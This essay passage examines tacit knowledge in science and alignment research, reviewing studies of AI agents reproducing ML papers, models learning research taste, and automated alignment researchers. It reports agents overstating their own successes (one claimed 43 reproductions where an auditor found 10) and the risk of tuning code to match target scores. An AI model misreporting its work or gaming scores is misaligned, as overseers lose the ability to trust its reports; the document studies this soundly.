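The social theorist Stephen Turner doubts that a community has any shared tacit knowledge to pass on. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he argues that people see each other's behaviour but never the habits behind it. A newcomer tries something, others correct her, and she adjusts until they accept what she does. This makes her behaviour resemble theirs without giving her the same habits, because different habits can lead to the same behaviour. On this view, the ten physicists have ten sets of habits, which are similar because they read similar textbooks and faced similar referees.

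Their replies fit this quite well. All ten declined to study Clapham's article, but for different reasons. Four brought up the citations, several relied on the evidence for relativity, and one theorist trusted calculations he had done years before. Collins read the replies differently. He wrote that in a field held together by a common language, a sample doesn't need to be chosen carefully because every member represents the whole, and he thought the common tone was clear after the first two or three answers. But this assumes that the members share something, which Turner questions.

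Collins has a better answer in his account of language, where usage keeps changing although no individual decides to change it. A physicist's sense of which disputes are over changes with her colleagues' because she keeps talking to them, whereas a habit that belonged only to her should stay as it was when she learned it. An account of her judgement that left out the group would not explain why it changes. Turner can accept that and still say the group is only individuals who keep correcting each other.

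On either view, a newcomer to alignment needs to stay in contact with people who will correct her. The two views differ about unfamiliar cases. If Turner is right, researchers from the same group might agree on every familiar proposal and then disagree about a new one, because their different habits had happened to produce the same answers until then. Collins would expect most of them to react alike. Someone could test this by sending an unfamiliar proposal separately to each member of a research group and comparing their reasons as well as their verdicts.

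### What a researcher can keep up alone

An interpretability researcher who returns after five years away from the field will probably still notice when an experiment fails to separate two causes, because she learned to do this from her own failed experiments. This part of her taste is individual, and she could even have improved it while she was away by working on problems in another subject and recording her predictions.

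Her sense of what is new, which objections people have stopped answering and what result would surprise them will be out of date. Reading will help her catch up on what people have published, but it will help less with what they have dropped, because researchers seldom announce that they have stopped taking an idea seriously. This part of her taste is collective, and it makes a community's actions polimorphic, in Collins's term, since the same experiment can be a contribution one year and a repetition five years later.

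Nanda and Wentworth seem to disagree about how well research taste transfers between fields. Nanda says that taste from other fields often transfers poorly and can bring bad habits. Wentworth says that physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see immediately how to start on them. He thinks they do this by noticing a resemblance to something they already know and borrowing the mathematics. He also thinks a motivated person could learn most of what this requires by studying alone. Both may be right, if mathematical tools transfer well and a sense of priorities does not. But Wentworth is the one judging whether the physicists have found a way to start, and he likes the kind of research that physicists do.

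Wentworth's commenters also argued about whether anyone can do this sort of work alone. One said that Einstein went years without publishable results on his main question, and another said that he worked largely by himself. A third replied that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters in his life and received more than 16,200, though the commenter didn't know how many were technical. The same commenter added that a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann, had helped Einstein with general relativity. Einstein apparently had both kinds of taste and was willing to stay with a problem that others were not working on.

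A community that relies on its members' sense of what to ignore will sometimes ignore someone who has noticed what everyone else missed. One of the physicists who turned down Clapham's article told Collins that he knew about "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". Another said it would take an enormous effort to find out whether Clapham had seen something new, and he had to choose where to spend his time.

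## Can machines recover the implementation details that papers leave out?

An AI agent that tries to reproduce a machine-learning paper has to work out the details the paper leaves out, as Huang and colleagues had to do for learning from human feedback. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PaperRepro, an agent designed around Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. PaperRepro reads a paper, writes a program that carries out the method, and tries to match the results of the authors' own program. It comes much closer than earlier systems did, but most of the knowledge it recovers is probably relational, even where Li and colleagues label it differently.

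### Defining each kind by what it takes to recover it

A programmer who reproduces a paper has to make many small decisions, such as how to prepare the data or which loss function to use. Li and colleagues classify these decisions by the resources an agent needs to get them right.

| What the agent has | Tacit knowledge it can now recover |
|---|---|
| R₀: the paper alone | None |
| R₁: R₀, plus the papers it cites and their code | Relational |
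| R₂: R₁, plus feedback from running its own program | Somatic |
| R₃: R₂, plus papers, code and feedback from across the community | Collective |

Collective knowledge, for example, is the set of decisions

{φ : R₂ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ},

where R ⊢ φ means that the agent can get decision φ right with resources R. Tacit knowledge as a whole is everything the agent cannot get right with R₀ but can with R₃.

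The definition depends on the agent, since a better-informed agent may guess correctly from the paper alone. This is a strength, because it follows Soler and Zwart's advice to say for whom something is tacit. The classification also depends on the order of the resources. A standard way of preparing data is relational if a cited paper's code uses it, somatic if the agent can find it by trial and error, and collective only if neither works. The same convention can therefore be relational for one paper and collective for another.

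### How PaperRepro works

PaperRepro starts with the cited papers that have public code. Five AI reviewers rank them by how useful their code would be, and the agent keeps the best few. It then decides which components to reuse from each, which to adapt and which to write from scratch. In recommendation and time-series tasks, more than 70 per cent of the first draft came from other people's code.

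One example is PGL, a recommendation model that links similar items in a graph. Code from one earlier model, FREEDOM, builds the graph once and leaves it fixed, while code from another, LATTICE, keeps changing it. PaperRepro gave FREEDOM a relevance weight of 0.45 and LATTICE 0.37. It adds 0.15 for code that needs no adaptation, which raised FREEDOM to 0.60, so it chose the fixed graph. The original PGL also used a fixed graph.

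Next, the agent runs its draft program. It reads the error messages, training logs and scores, compares the scores with the target scores, and edits the program. It repeats this until the scores are close enough or it runs out of attempts.

For the collective step, Li and colleagues had the agent practise on 191 older papers, grouped by how similar their implementations were. A language model looked for patterns in each group's results. It kept a pattern if it recurred in about half of the group's papers and improved results on a separate set of 30. On recommendation tasks that use images and text, the first round of practice produced simple engineering rules, such as keeping data on the same device. The second produced training tricks, and the third broader advice about simplifying the design.

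### What happened without each step

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers covering ten tasks in recommendation, time-series analysis and graph learning. None of these tasks is about alignment. They ran it and five other systems on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and measured each result by its performance gap. If the authors' program scores a and the agent's scores b, the gap is

|a − b| / max(a, b).

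If the original is 80 per cent accurate and the copy 72 per cent, the gap is 10 per cent. A copy that is more accurate than the original also has a gap. A program that does not run scores zero, so its gap is 100 per cent.

PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04 per cent, compared with 34.72 per cent for AutoReproduce, the best of the other systems. PaperRepro's gap was smallest on long-term forecasting, at 3.27 per cent, and largest on detecting anomalies in time series, at 25.44 per cent. Li and colleagues then removed one step at a time in two of the three domains.

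| Version | Gap in recommendation | Gap in time series |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Without the relational step | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| Without the collective step | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| Without selecting the cited papers | 44.33% | 47.66% |
| Without feedback from running the code | 49.55% | 52.33% |

These figures do not measure how much knowledge of each kind a paper leaves out. In recommendation, the four increases over the full system's gap add up to 109 percentage points, but no gap can exceed 100 per cent, so the steps must overlap or depend on each other. The relational step may look unimportant because an agent without it can still recover many of the same details by running its program or consulting the community's patterns. Measuring the kinds as Li and colleagues define them would require starting with the paper and adding the resources in order.

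Crashes could explain the largest increase, which brought the gap for recommendation programs to 49.55 per cent when the agent had no feedback. The gap would have been the same if 43 per cent of those programs had failed to run and the rest had matched the originals as well as before. Li and colleagues do not say how many crashed. An agent that cannot run its code cannot fix even a trivial bug, and fixing one may not require any knowledge that the paper's authors had.

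Independent researchers will need the code to check the results, and Li and colleagues promise to release it once the paper is accepted. Their appendix lists test papers on filling in missing data and on graphs that change over time, but the results table has two other graph tasks instead. They say they chose test papers recent enough that the model was unlikely to have seen them in training, but at least three had been online since 2024.

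### Are these Collins's three kinds?

Li and colleagues compare each attempt with the original authors' program, which already contains every decision that the comparison counts as tacit. All of this knowledge is therefore already written down, at least in a form a computer can use. Most of it is relational, because a willing author could supply it by sharing the program or answering a question.

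The definition also leaves out anything the four sets of resources cannot recover. If no paper, program or test run reveals why the authors made a choice, that choice does not count as tacit knowledge, although it is the kind Collins finds most interesting. Some of what the authors know also never becomes a decision in the program. The final code contains the learning rate they chose, but usually not the ones they rejected, the runs they distrusted or their reasons for working on the problem. Another team could reproduce the result without knowing any of this and still not know what to try next.

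Li and colleagues describe somatic knowledge as rooted in experience and intuition. Their examples are the order of dimensions in an array, ways to keep calculations numerically stable, and the training schedule. A programmer may learn these by running code and seeing what breaks, but she can then write each down in a line or two. In Collins's terms, they are closer to unrecognized knowledge, like the length of the laser's top lead.

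The collective step has a similar problem. Li and colleagues gave four models the patterns that another model had collected, and the four models' results improved by an average of 9 to 13 per cent. The researchers say this confirms that the knowledge is collective, because it does not belong to any one model. But if the recorded patterns help models that took no part in collecting them, the record has made the knowledge explicit. The patterns had been hard to see because they were spread over many programs, so they are what Collins calls logistically demanding knowledge.

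The label has some merit, since these are conventions of a community and can go out of date. They did not go out of date quickly here, as patterns from practice papers dated 2024 or earlier still helped with papers mostly from 2025. But a list of common practices does not tell a newcomer which departures from them other researchers would accept, or when a practice has become embarrassing.

The experiment also gives the agent a score to aim for. This is fair in one sense, because a person reproducing a paper also knows the published result, and the laser builders knew what a working laser would do. But an agent can keep adjusting a program until its score matches without finding the choices the authors made. Li and colleagues had three experts per task rate the programs for faithfulness to the method, correct settings and completeness. PaperRepro averaged 8.49 out of 10 and AutoReproduce 6.23,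 so PaperRepro was probably doing more than adjusting programs to match the score. But in research with no published result to match, the agent would lose its best source of feedback.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) removes this help. Its 310 tasks come from 100 papers published since 1990. In each task, the agent has to recreate a missing figure by running the experiments, and only the judge sees the original figure.

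### When the authors release no code

PaperRepro worked in fields where many papers share much of their code, and it had practised on similar papers. Agents do much worse on a broader mix of papers. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. For each paper, the agents had to match one result that supported its main claim, within a set tolerance. One paper presents a way to adapt a model that handles images and text, and the target was an accuracy of about 79.42 per cent on a set of satellite images.

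The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41 per cent of the results when the authors had released their code, data and trained model, 27 per cent when it had to train the model itself, and 12 per cent when there was no code. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced 15 per cent without code. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, and stronger models might do better. The agents may also have seen some of the released code in training, which would inflate their scores on those papers.

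These rates are not comparable with PaperRepro's gap, because a program that comes within 10 per cent of every published number could fail every time if the tolerance is 5 per cent. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* reports an older human benchmark, in which its author tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162, or 64 per cent. He chose the papers and the standards of success himself, so that figure is not a fair comparison for the agents either.

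In earlier tests, results depended heavily on what the agent was given. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have almost mastered CORE-Bench, in which they rerun released code that is known to work. PaperBench instead withholds the code for 20 papers and grades agents on criteria written with the original authors. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a cheaper version that grades the code without running it, so it cannot catch mistakes that appear only when the program runs. Those were the mistakes PaperRepro most needed feedback to fix.

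### Which details still cause failure?

When the authors had released no code, the agents in the NeurIPS test often rebuilt a method without checking any part of it against a number in the paper. This was the main failure in 38 of 132 attempts. In another 24, they ran the wrong experiment. Successful agents that had to rebuild a component checked it against a number in the paper before using much computing time on it. A careful human researcher would do the same, and this practice is easy to put into words.

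Released code brings different problems. In 38 of the 400 attempts, the agent measured the wrong model or file, and stronger agents did this about as often as weaker ones. For seven papers, a setting in a released configuration file or model description differed from the one in the paper. An agent can try both settings to see which matches the published result, but if neither does, it may have to ask the authors. Some failures were unrelated to what the authors knew. For example, several software packages had no ready-made version for the processors that Salunkhe and colleagues used. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved this by building the package from source.

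Computing power was rarely the limit, since failed attempts used on average only 29 per cent of their computing allowance. The agents also assessed their own work poorly. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but a separate AI auditor counted only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, fewer than the 27 the auditor counted.

In 76 attempts, an agent ran what looked like the right experiment but still missed the target. The agent may have lacked a detail that the paper left out, but chance, different hardware or an error in the paper could also explain the miss. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to help them distinguish these causes. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce social science findings and traced failures both to the agents' mistakes and to papers that gave too little detail.

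A larger exercise in the summer of 2026 left the same uncertainty. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from another large conference. An automated judge counted 266 papers, or 12 per cent, as fully reproduced. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. The teams may have tested different claims or worked at different scales, but some may have filled the same gap in a paper in different ways.

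*Replicating ML Papers with Agents* reports a more encouraging result. A coding agent turned each paper's claims into a list of targets and could not finish until its files contained evidence for them. It matched all 158 targets in twelve runs, but the test covered only four papers, and the runs differed in how closely they matched the papers' numbers.

Readers already ask for many of the missing details in public. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses questions and complaints people posted about the code of 1,149 recent papers as a record of obstacles to reproducing them. When an author answers such a question, relational knowledge becomes explicit and available to later agents.

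### Interpretability papers

Interpretability provides a test closer to alignment. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were AI agents' attempts to replicate established papers, ten were agents' answers to open questions, and ten were repositories written by people. A second AI system reran the work and checked it against a list of requirements.

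More than 90 per cent of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, though the standard was strict: one failed check in any of three runs was enough. Many failures were ordinary programming errors, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. In others, the researchers had left out information, including how they selected their data, and this became clear only when the checker tried to repeat the work.

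In one replication, an agent studied how a model predicts several tokens in a row to form an acronym. It reported a correlation of 0.66 for the mechanism it found, but the checker got 0.72 when it reran the work. The agent had calculated the correlation on only some of the examples. The checker's figure was better, but a reader of the report could not have known that the two figures measured different things.

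Bai and colleagues also had human experts apply the same checks. The AI checker agreed with the experts more than 80 per cent of the time when it could run the code, but only about 45 per cent on average when it could not. An agent that only reads the record of an experiment therefore misjudges much of it, even when the record includes all the code.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can do interpretability research themselves, not just replicate it, using 20 tasks involving a model's features. The agents came close to an expert baseline at finding features that distinguish one concept from another, but were much worse at finding features that would steer the model's behaviour when changed. Success depended more on choosing informative counterexamples and interpreting the results correctly than on exploring more.

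## Can a community's judgement be learned from its written record?

An agent that rebuilds a published experiment doesn't have to decide whether the experiment was worth doing. That decision takes research taste, and researchers learn part of it by working among others in their field. A language model might be able to learn that part by reading instead, but only if enough of the community's judgement gets into writing.

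### The case against

Collins and Thorne argue that a community's written record contains too little of its judgement for anyone to learn that judgement from text alone. In their account, a new idea starts in conversation among a few experts who trust one another, and most new ideas die there. The survivors move on to emails, preprints and journals, and a few become settled science that engineers can apply. Language models learn mainly from text, so an idea reaches them only after the experts have begun to decide what to take seriously and what to ignore, as the gravitational-wave physicists did with the fringe paper.

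Collins and Thorne allow that a model might reach some of the same verdicts from text alone, because mainstream physicists seldom write about fringe ideas. They doubt that physicists would accept this as a substitute. A rule that trusts an idea according to how much people have written about it would reject every radical new one. This is a good objection to counting words, but a model could also learn from the record how earlier radical ideas fared. It would, however, read much more about those that survived.

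Collins and Thorne's own experiment uses the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle. A car is in one of three boxes and a goat is in each of the other two. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat. Box A still has a one-in-three chance of holding the car, so switching to box B doubles the contestant's chance of winning it. Collins and Thorne set the game "after the apocalypse" and asked whether the contestant should switch. In April 2025, the answer from all 20 models they tried was yes. The ten people whose answers they analysed all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat, in which case the contestant should stay with box A.

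Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail on questions nobody has discussed in writing. They expect later models to pass once people have written about the new puzzle, and they would not count that as better reasoning. This makes their explanation hard to test, since a later success could come from either the new writing or better reasoning. One case they report doesn't fit the explanation. Collins invented a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT answered it perfectly, which they admit they can't explain. The human sample is also weak. Collins and Thorne left out four of the fourteen replies, including two bare answers that may have overlooked the value of a goat.

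Collins and Thorne concede that the technology is reaching the point where someone could place a model in a group of gravitational-wave physicists and let it learn from their conversation, as Collins did over 45 years. They think the model, like Collins, would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole before joining the specialists. Physicists meet ideas in a structured order, whereas models take in text haphazardly. But general physics is the part of a physicist's education that textbooks and exercises cover best, so a model may be at less of a disadvantage here than Collins was. It would still miss years of having teachers correct its work.

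Collins and Thorne also make an exception for what they call hypernormal science. In some fields, such as molecular biology, researchers agree so fully on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles, and machines could contribute at the research front. Alignment researchers are far from that level of agreement, since they disagree about what progress is.

### Learning from where papers appeared

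Journals rarely publish their reasons for accepting a paper, but they leave a large record of what they accepted. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tests whether language models can learn from that record. The paper calls evaluative judgement a clear case of collective tacit knowledge. Individual reviewers cannot fully explain their judgements and agree only slightly more than chance would predict, yet a field as a whole ranks work fairly consistently.

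For each of eight social sciences, experts sorted journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, they rated the Academy of Management Journal exceptional and the Journal of Managerial Psychology limited. A language model summarised articles from the sorted journals as pitches of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. One pitch describes a study of how recruiters react to applicants who list video gaming skills on their CVs. The model under test reads a pitch and names the tier of the journal that published the article. Each tier supplies a quarter of the pitches, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

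Gong and colleagues fine-tuned three fairly cheap models separately for each field, using 2,094 to 5,593 pitches labelled with the correct tier. The test articles all appeared after June 2025. For comparison, they gave the same pitches to models without this training, along with a written description of each tier.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without the training |
|---|---:|---:|
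| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Picking the best model after the test inflates these figures slightly, but every fine-tuned model beat the same model without fine-tuning in every field. Fine-tuning the smallest commercial model cost about $10 per field.

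In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who rated eight pitches each. Their majority vote was right for 41.6 per cent of the 89 pitches on which they did not tie. Eleven leading models from March 2026 averaged 31.1 per cent, even with written criteria for novelty and usefulness. The models tended to rate leniently or to put most pitches in the same tier. Six never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the pitches in one tier.

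The experts were at a disadvantage because they had seen no examples of how the study's tiers apply in management, while the fine-tuned models had been trained on 4,479. The experts' agreement on the exact tier was only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement was higher, at 0.31, on a measure that gives credit for near misses. They shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places.

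The same may be true of the models before fine-tuning. When Gong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to pick the better of two management pitches, it chose the one from the higher tier 76 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 84 per cent afterwards. On the four-tier task, the management models had done no better than guessing before fine-tuning. Much of what they learned from fine-tuning was therefore probably where the field sets the boundaries between tiers. That is still knowledge of a community, but learning it is a smaller achievement than learning to tell good ideas from bad ones.

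### Is predicting the tier the same as judging quality?

Gong and colleagues note that a good idea can end up in a minor journal because the study was done badly, and that excellent methods and writing can get a modest idea into a top journal. They treat a journal's tier as a proxy for what a field values, not as a measure of merit, and warn that their models may inherit a field's bias towards incremental work and dominant paradigms.

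A model might also score well by recognising topics. The Leadership Quarterly is in the third tier, for example, so a model could gain a few points by calling pitches about leadership "fair". In some fields, some of the source journals mainly cover another subject, such as the tourism journals listed under sociology. Gong and colleagues held those out in additional checks, but specialised journals within a field raise the same problem. Gong and colleagues also say they removed the methods from the pitches, yet the pitch about gaming describes a two-by-two experiment.

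They reply that if surface clues were enough, the untrained models would have used them too. This is only partly convincing, because an untrained model wouldn't have learned which topics go with which tier in this set of journals. When Gong and colleagues tried instructions that named lists of journals, the leading models started matching pitches to journals by topic and style. The researchers regarded this as a leak and excluded those instructions from the main comparison.

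Two of their other tests are ambiguous. When they cut the pitches to 40 to 60 words, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, but a smaller model fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent, so the smaller model had relied heavily on details in the longer text. But even a short pitch reveals its topic. When they tested the management models on the other seven fields, average accuracy was only 32 to 38 per cent. This could be because each community has its own taste, or because the models had mostly learned which topics appear where. Comparing pitches on the same topic from different tiers would help separate the two explanations.

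Scientists' direct ratings are better evidence because they don't depend on journals. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had nearly 7,000 scientists who had written preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. A model trained on their preferences beat leading models by up to 27 per cent, and agreed with the scientists more than reviewers agreed with each other. Without such training, models gave most hypotheses similar, moderately high ratings. Together with Gong's results, this suggests that models can learn from examples some of what scientists prefer, even if journal tiers are a crude way to measure it.

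### Does alignment have a comparable record?

Alignment researchers do not generally agree on a ranking of journals. They often submit work on post-training and interpretability to machine-learning conferences, which record acceptances and prizes. Much of the theory appears on forums such as LessWrong, where readers vote on posts. Companies publish some of their research on their own blogs.

A model trained on conference decisions would learn what machine-learning reviewers like, which is not what Wentworth or the agent foundations theorists think matters, and one trained on forum votes would learn what appeals to the forum's readers. Combining the two would average the tastes of camps that disagree about which problems are worth solving. Management journal editors, by contrast, broadly agree on which journals are best, though they may draw the line between tiers in different places.

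The conference records do contain something that is hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including decisions by ICLR, the machine-learning conference. For each kind of judgement, they had algorithms search for criteria that could be written as a program or a sentence, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. They then measured

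articulability gap = accuracy of a model trained on the texts − accuracy of the written criteria.

Spangher and colleagues also estimated how much the criteria their algorithms had missed could add, with a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals have escaped their traps. Peer review and creative writing had the largest gaps, and the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement. The researchers say this is consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge but do not claim to have measured it. If the result holds for alignment papers, a written reviewing guide would leave out some of what reviewers respond to, even where a model could learn it from their decisions.

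The closest test for alignment is TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge model-generated research proposals, then tested whether leading models could tell which proposals the researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would get 77 per cent of the 92 comparisons right. The models got from about 41 to 60 per cent right, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest.

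With only 92 comparisons, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best model's result could be luck. The researchers' 77 per cent is well above that range, so they share some taste, and the leading models had learned little or none of it. But all the proposals were for empirical work, so TASTE cannot show whether experimenters and theorists would agree. Ninety-two comparisons are also far fewer than the thousands of examples Gong and colleagues used for each field. Bao and colleagues collected more ratings, but they had to invite the people who wrote 121,640 preprints, and alignment has far fewer researchers.

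### Rebuilding two scholars from their publications

A person's publications also record how that person reasons. In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) tried to reconstruct the reasoning of two leading scholars in critical heritage studies, a field that examines who decides what counts as heritage and why. They used only the scholars' published work, 68 books, chapters and papers for one and 35 for the other.

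Deng and Liu looked for eight kinds of regularity, including how each scholar defines a subject, how the scholar tells a strong argument from a weak one, and which moves the scholar refuses to make. They kept a feature only if it appeared in at least two texts or three separate arguments. They then turned the features into instructions for GPT-5.4, without further training. Each of the resulting "scholar-bots" commented on a doctoral proposal, reviewed a manuscript, wrote lectures and took part in panel discussions.

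Three senior academics assessed the work and passed every review and every set of comments on the proposal. Overall, they placed both bots at or above the level of Senior Lecturer in Australia, which Deng and Liu equate with a tenured associate professor in the United States. One assessor gave the second scholar's bot average scores of 4.6 out of 5 for peer review, 4.4 for supervision and 4.2 for lecturing. The assessors also found that one bot was better at policing the boundaries of a concept and the other at turning concepts into research designs, as Deng and Liu expected from the scholars' own work. Ten research students who tried the bots gave them average ratings of 6.4 to 6.8 out of 7 on five qualities.

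The sample is very small, and the tests were not independent of the researchers. All ten students knew the author who ran the study. That author also produced the proposal, the manuscript and the slides for the panel. Deng and Liu say that ordinary versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude did not reach a passing standard on the same tasks, but this was the author's judgement, and they don't report those trials in full. GPT-5.4 may therefore account for much of the result.

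High marks also don't show that a bot would make the same judgements as the scholar. Someone could test this by giving both a manuscript neither had seen and comparing their reviews.

Some alignment researchers have published enough for a similar attempt. A model could easily find Christiano's habit of looking for failure stories, since he describes it himself. It would have more trouble finding what made him move on from iterated amplification, a decision he couldn't reduce to a rule.

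### Relational or collective?

Deng and Liu call the knowledge they extracted predominantly relational, whereas Gong and colleagues call theirs collective. Both rely on Collins's book.

Deng and Liu's label fits, so far as their method worked, because it produced written instructions, so the scholars' habits could be put into words. Deng and Liu think the scholars rarely state these habits as rules because their readers already share the background. They also think most of the scholars' collective and somatic knowledge remains out of reach, but that universities can do without it for tasks such as reviewing and supervision.

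Gong's case is harder because Collins said he could foresee no way to make collective knowledge explicit, yet a model that cost $10 to train now reproduces part of a field's judgement. Collins's four senses of "explicit" help to explain this, because Gong and colleagues mechanized the judgement without elaborating it. They can't read the field's standards out of the trained model any more than they can get them from an editor. In management, models trained to reason in writing before naming a tier reached only 40.3 per cent accuracy, compared with at least 55 per cent for models trained to give the label directly. A newcomer could still practise with such a model by guessing a tier and checking the answer, much as Nanda advises students to predict what a mentor will say.

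Whether knowledge is relational or collective also affects how long a written record of it stays useful. Relational knowledge needs writing down only once, unless the facts change, but collective knowledge goes out of date. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 got 46.7 per cent of the recent pitches right, while the same model trained on newer papers got 58.3 per cent. The model trained on older papers rated about 50 per cent more pitches exceptional than it should have, which the researchers attribute to rising standards. It also had a quarter fewer examples to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

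So the model has to keep learning from new decisions made by people. Gong and colleagues suggest using their models to sort submissions, letting confident verdicts stand and sending uncertain cases to reviewers. If journals did this, the models' verdicts would enter the record used to train later models. The standard might then no longer reflect what people in the field think.

Whether researchers' judgement is relational or collective matters to an alignment agenda mainly because it affects whether the work can continue without them. If the judgement is relational, outsiders could continue the work from a thorough account of it. A model could learn some collective judgement from the researchers' decisions, but somebody would still have to keep making those decisions.

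Gong's results count against the strong claim that a learner can acquire collective knowledge only by taking part in the community. They are weaker evidence against Collins and Thorne's argument about new ideas, because every pitch came from a paper that a journal had accepted, so experts had already done much of their sorting. The test included no ideas that people dropped after a conversation, or that the whole field rejected and later accepted.

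### Who chooses the problem?

Other tests ask models to make decisions within alignment and AI research. In most of them, people have already chosen the problem.

*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, a LessWrong post, describes a test in which models propose ablations for existing safety papers. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much it contributed. Choosing a good one takes taste, but the research question and the method are already given. One commenter liked the idea but did not trust the results, because a figure implied that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had memorised a paper that came out in December 2025. A model that has memorised a paper can repeat its ablations without choosing any itself, so the test needs a reliable way to detect memorisation.

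*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) uses a human paper as the answer key. It breaks the paper into single choices, each with a plausible alternative, and tests whether an AI system's paper makes the same choices. One kind of question is whether a result appears as a headline finding or only as a supporting check. This is close to Nanda's idea of finding the one claim that other people need to hear. But people supply the problem and the measure of success, and a system would lose the point for making a different choice from the human researchers, even if its choice was better.

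The most ambitious of these tests lets agents look for solutions of their own. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. Their agents looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, without making the model less capable. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

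headroom closed = (score with the method − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score).

If a model behaves safely in 60 per cent of cases and a method raises this to 80 per cent, the method closes half the headroom. For deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and the model it produced was safer in a separate audit that used longer conversations. That result makes it less likely that the agents had merely found a way to score well on the original tests.

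People chose the failures and the benchmarks in this experiment, and the agents could learn from scores as they worked. Researchers who choose between proposals, as in TASTE, have to do so before there are any scores. The two results are compatible, because an agent may be poor at predicting which idea experienced researchers will prefer and still find a better one by trying many and measuring each. That works only where a measure exists. A method that scores well against deception is useful if the benchmark tests for the kind of deception that people worry about, and whether it does was one of the judgements that people still had to make.

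## Which kinds do the main alignment agendas depend on?

A research group can have a lot of tacit knowledge without depending on it. If the only person who knows how to restart an old server leaves, her colleagues may spend a weekend working it out, but the research will continue. Someone who knew which results to distrust may be much harder to replace.

One way to test what an agenda depends on is to imagine that competent newcomers have its full written record (papers, code, data and notes) but cannot contact the authors. The agenda depends on a piece of tacit knowledge if, without it, the newcomers could not continue the work or could do so only with great difficulty. To continue the work, they must be able to choose the next experiment as well as repeat the last one. Research is slow for everybody, so their progress should be compared with what they would achieve with the authors' help.

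Nobody appears to have tried to reproduce the work of an alignment agenda without help from the people who developed it. The closest comparison is the spread of nuclear weapons, in which several countries set out to build weapons that another country had already built, mostly without help from the original designers.

### Rebuilding the bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who wanted the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them, even with the old documents.

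The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had expected an easy job. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), which includes a version of the study, MacKenzie quotes Robert Oppenheimer's estimate that the theoretical problems needed three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones. The laboratory he directed at Los Alamos grew to about 3,000 technical staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that technological skill had proved as important as nuclear physics.

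People in later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and some programmes had much more than that to work with, but none of these four was faster than the original.

| Country | Programme began | First successful test | What the designers had from an earlier programme |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | There was no earlier programme |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed diagram and description from a spy |
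| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Some shredded but legible Soviet papers |

The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the American design. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said later that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The British team hoped its manual would spare it from repeating the work done at Los Alamos, but the team took five years and changed the design along the way.

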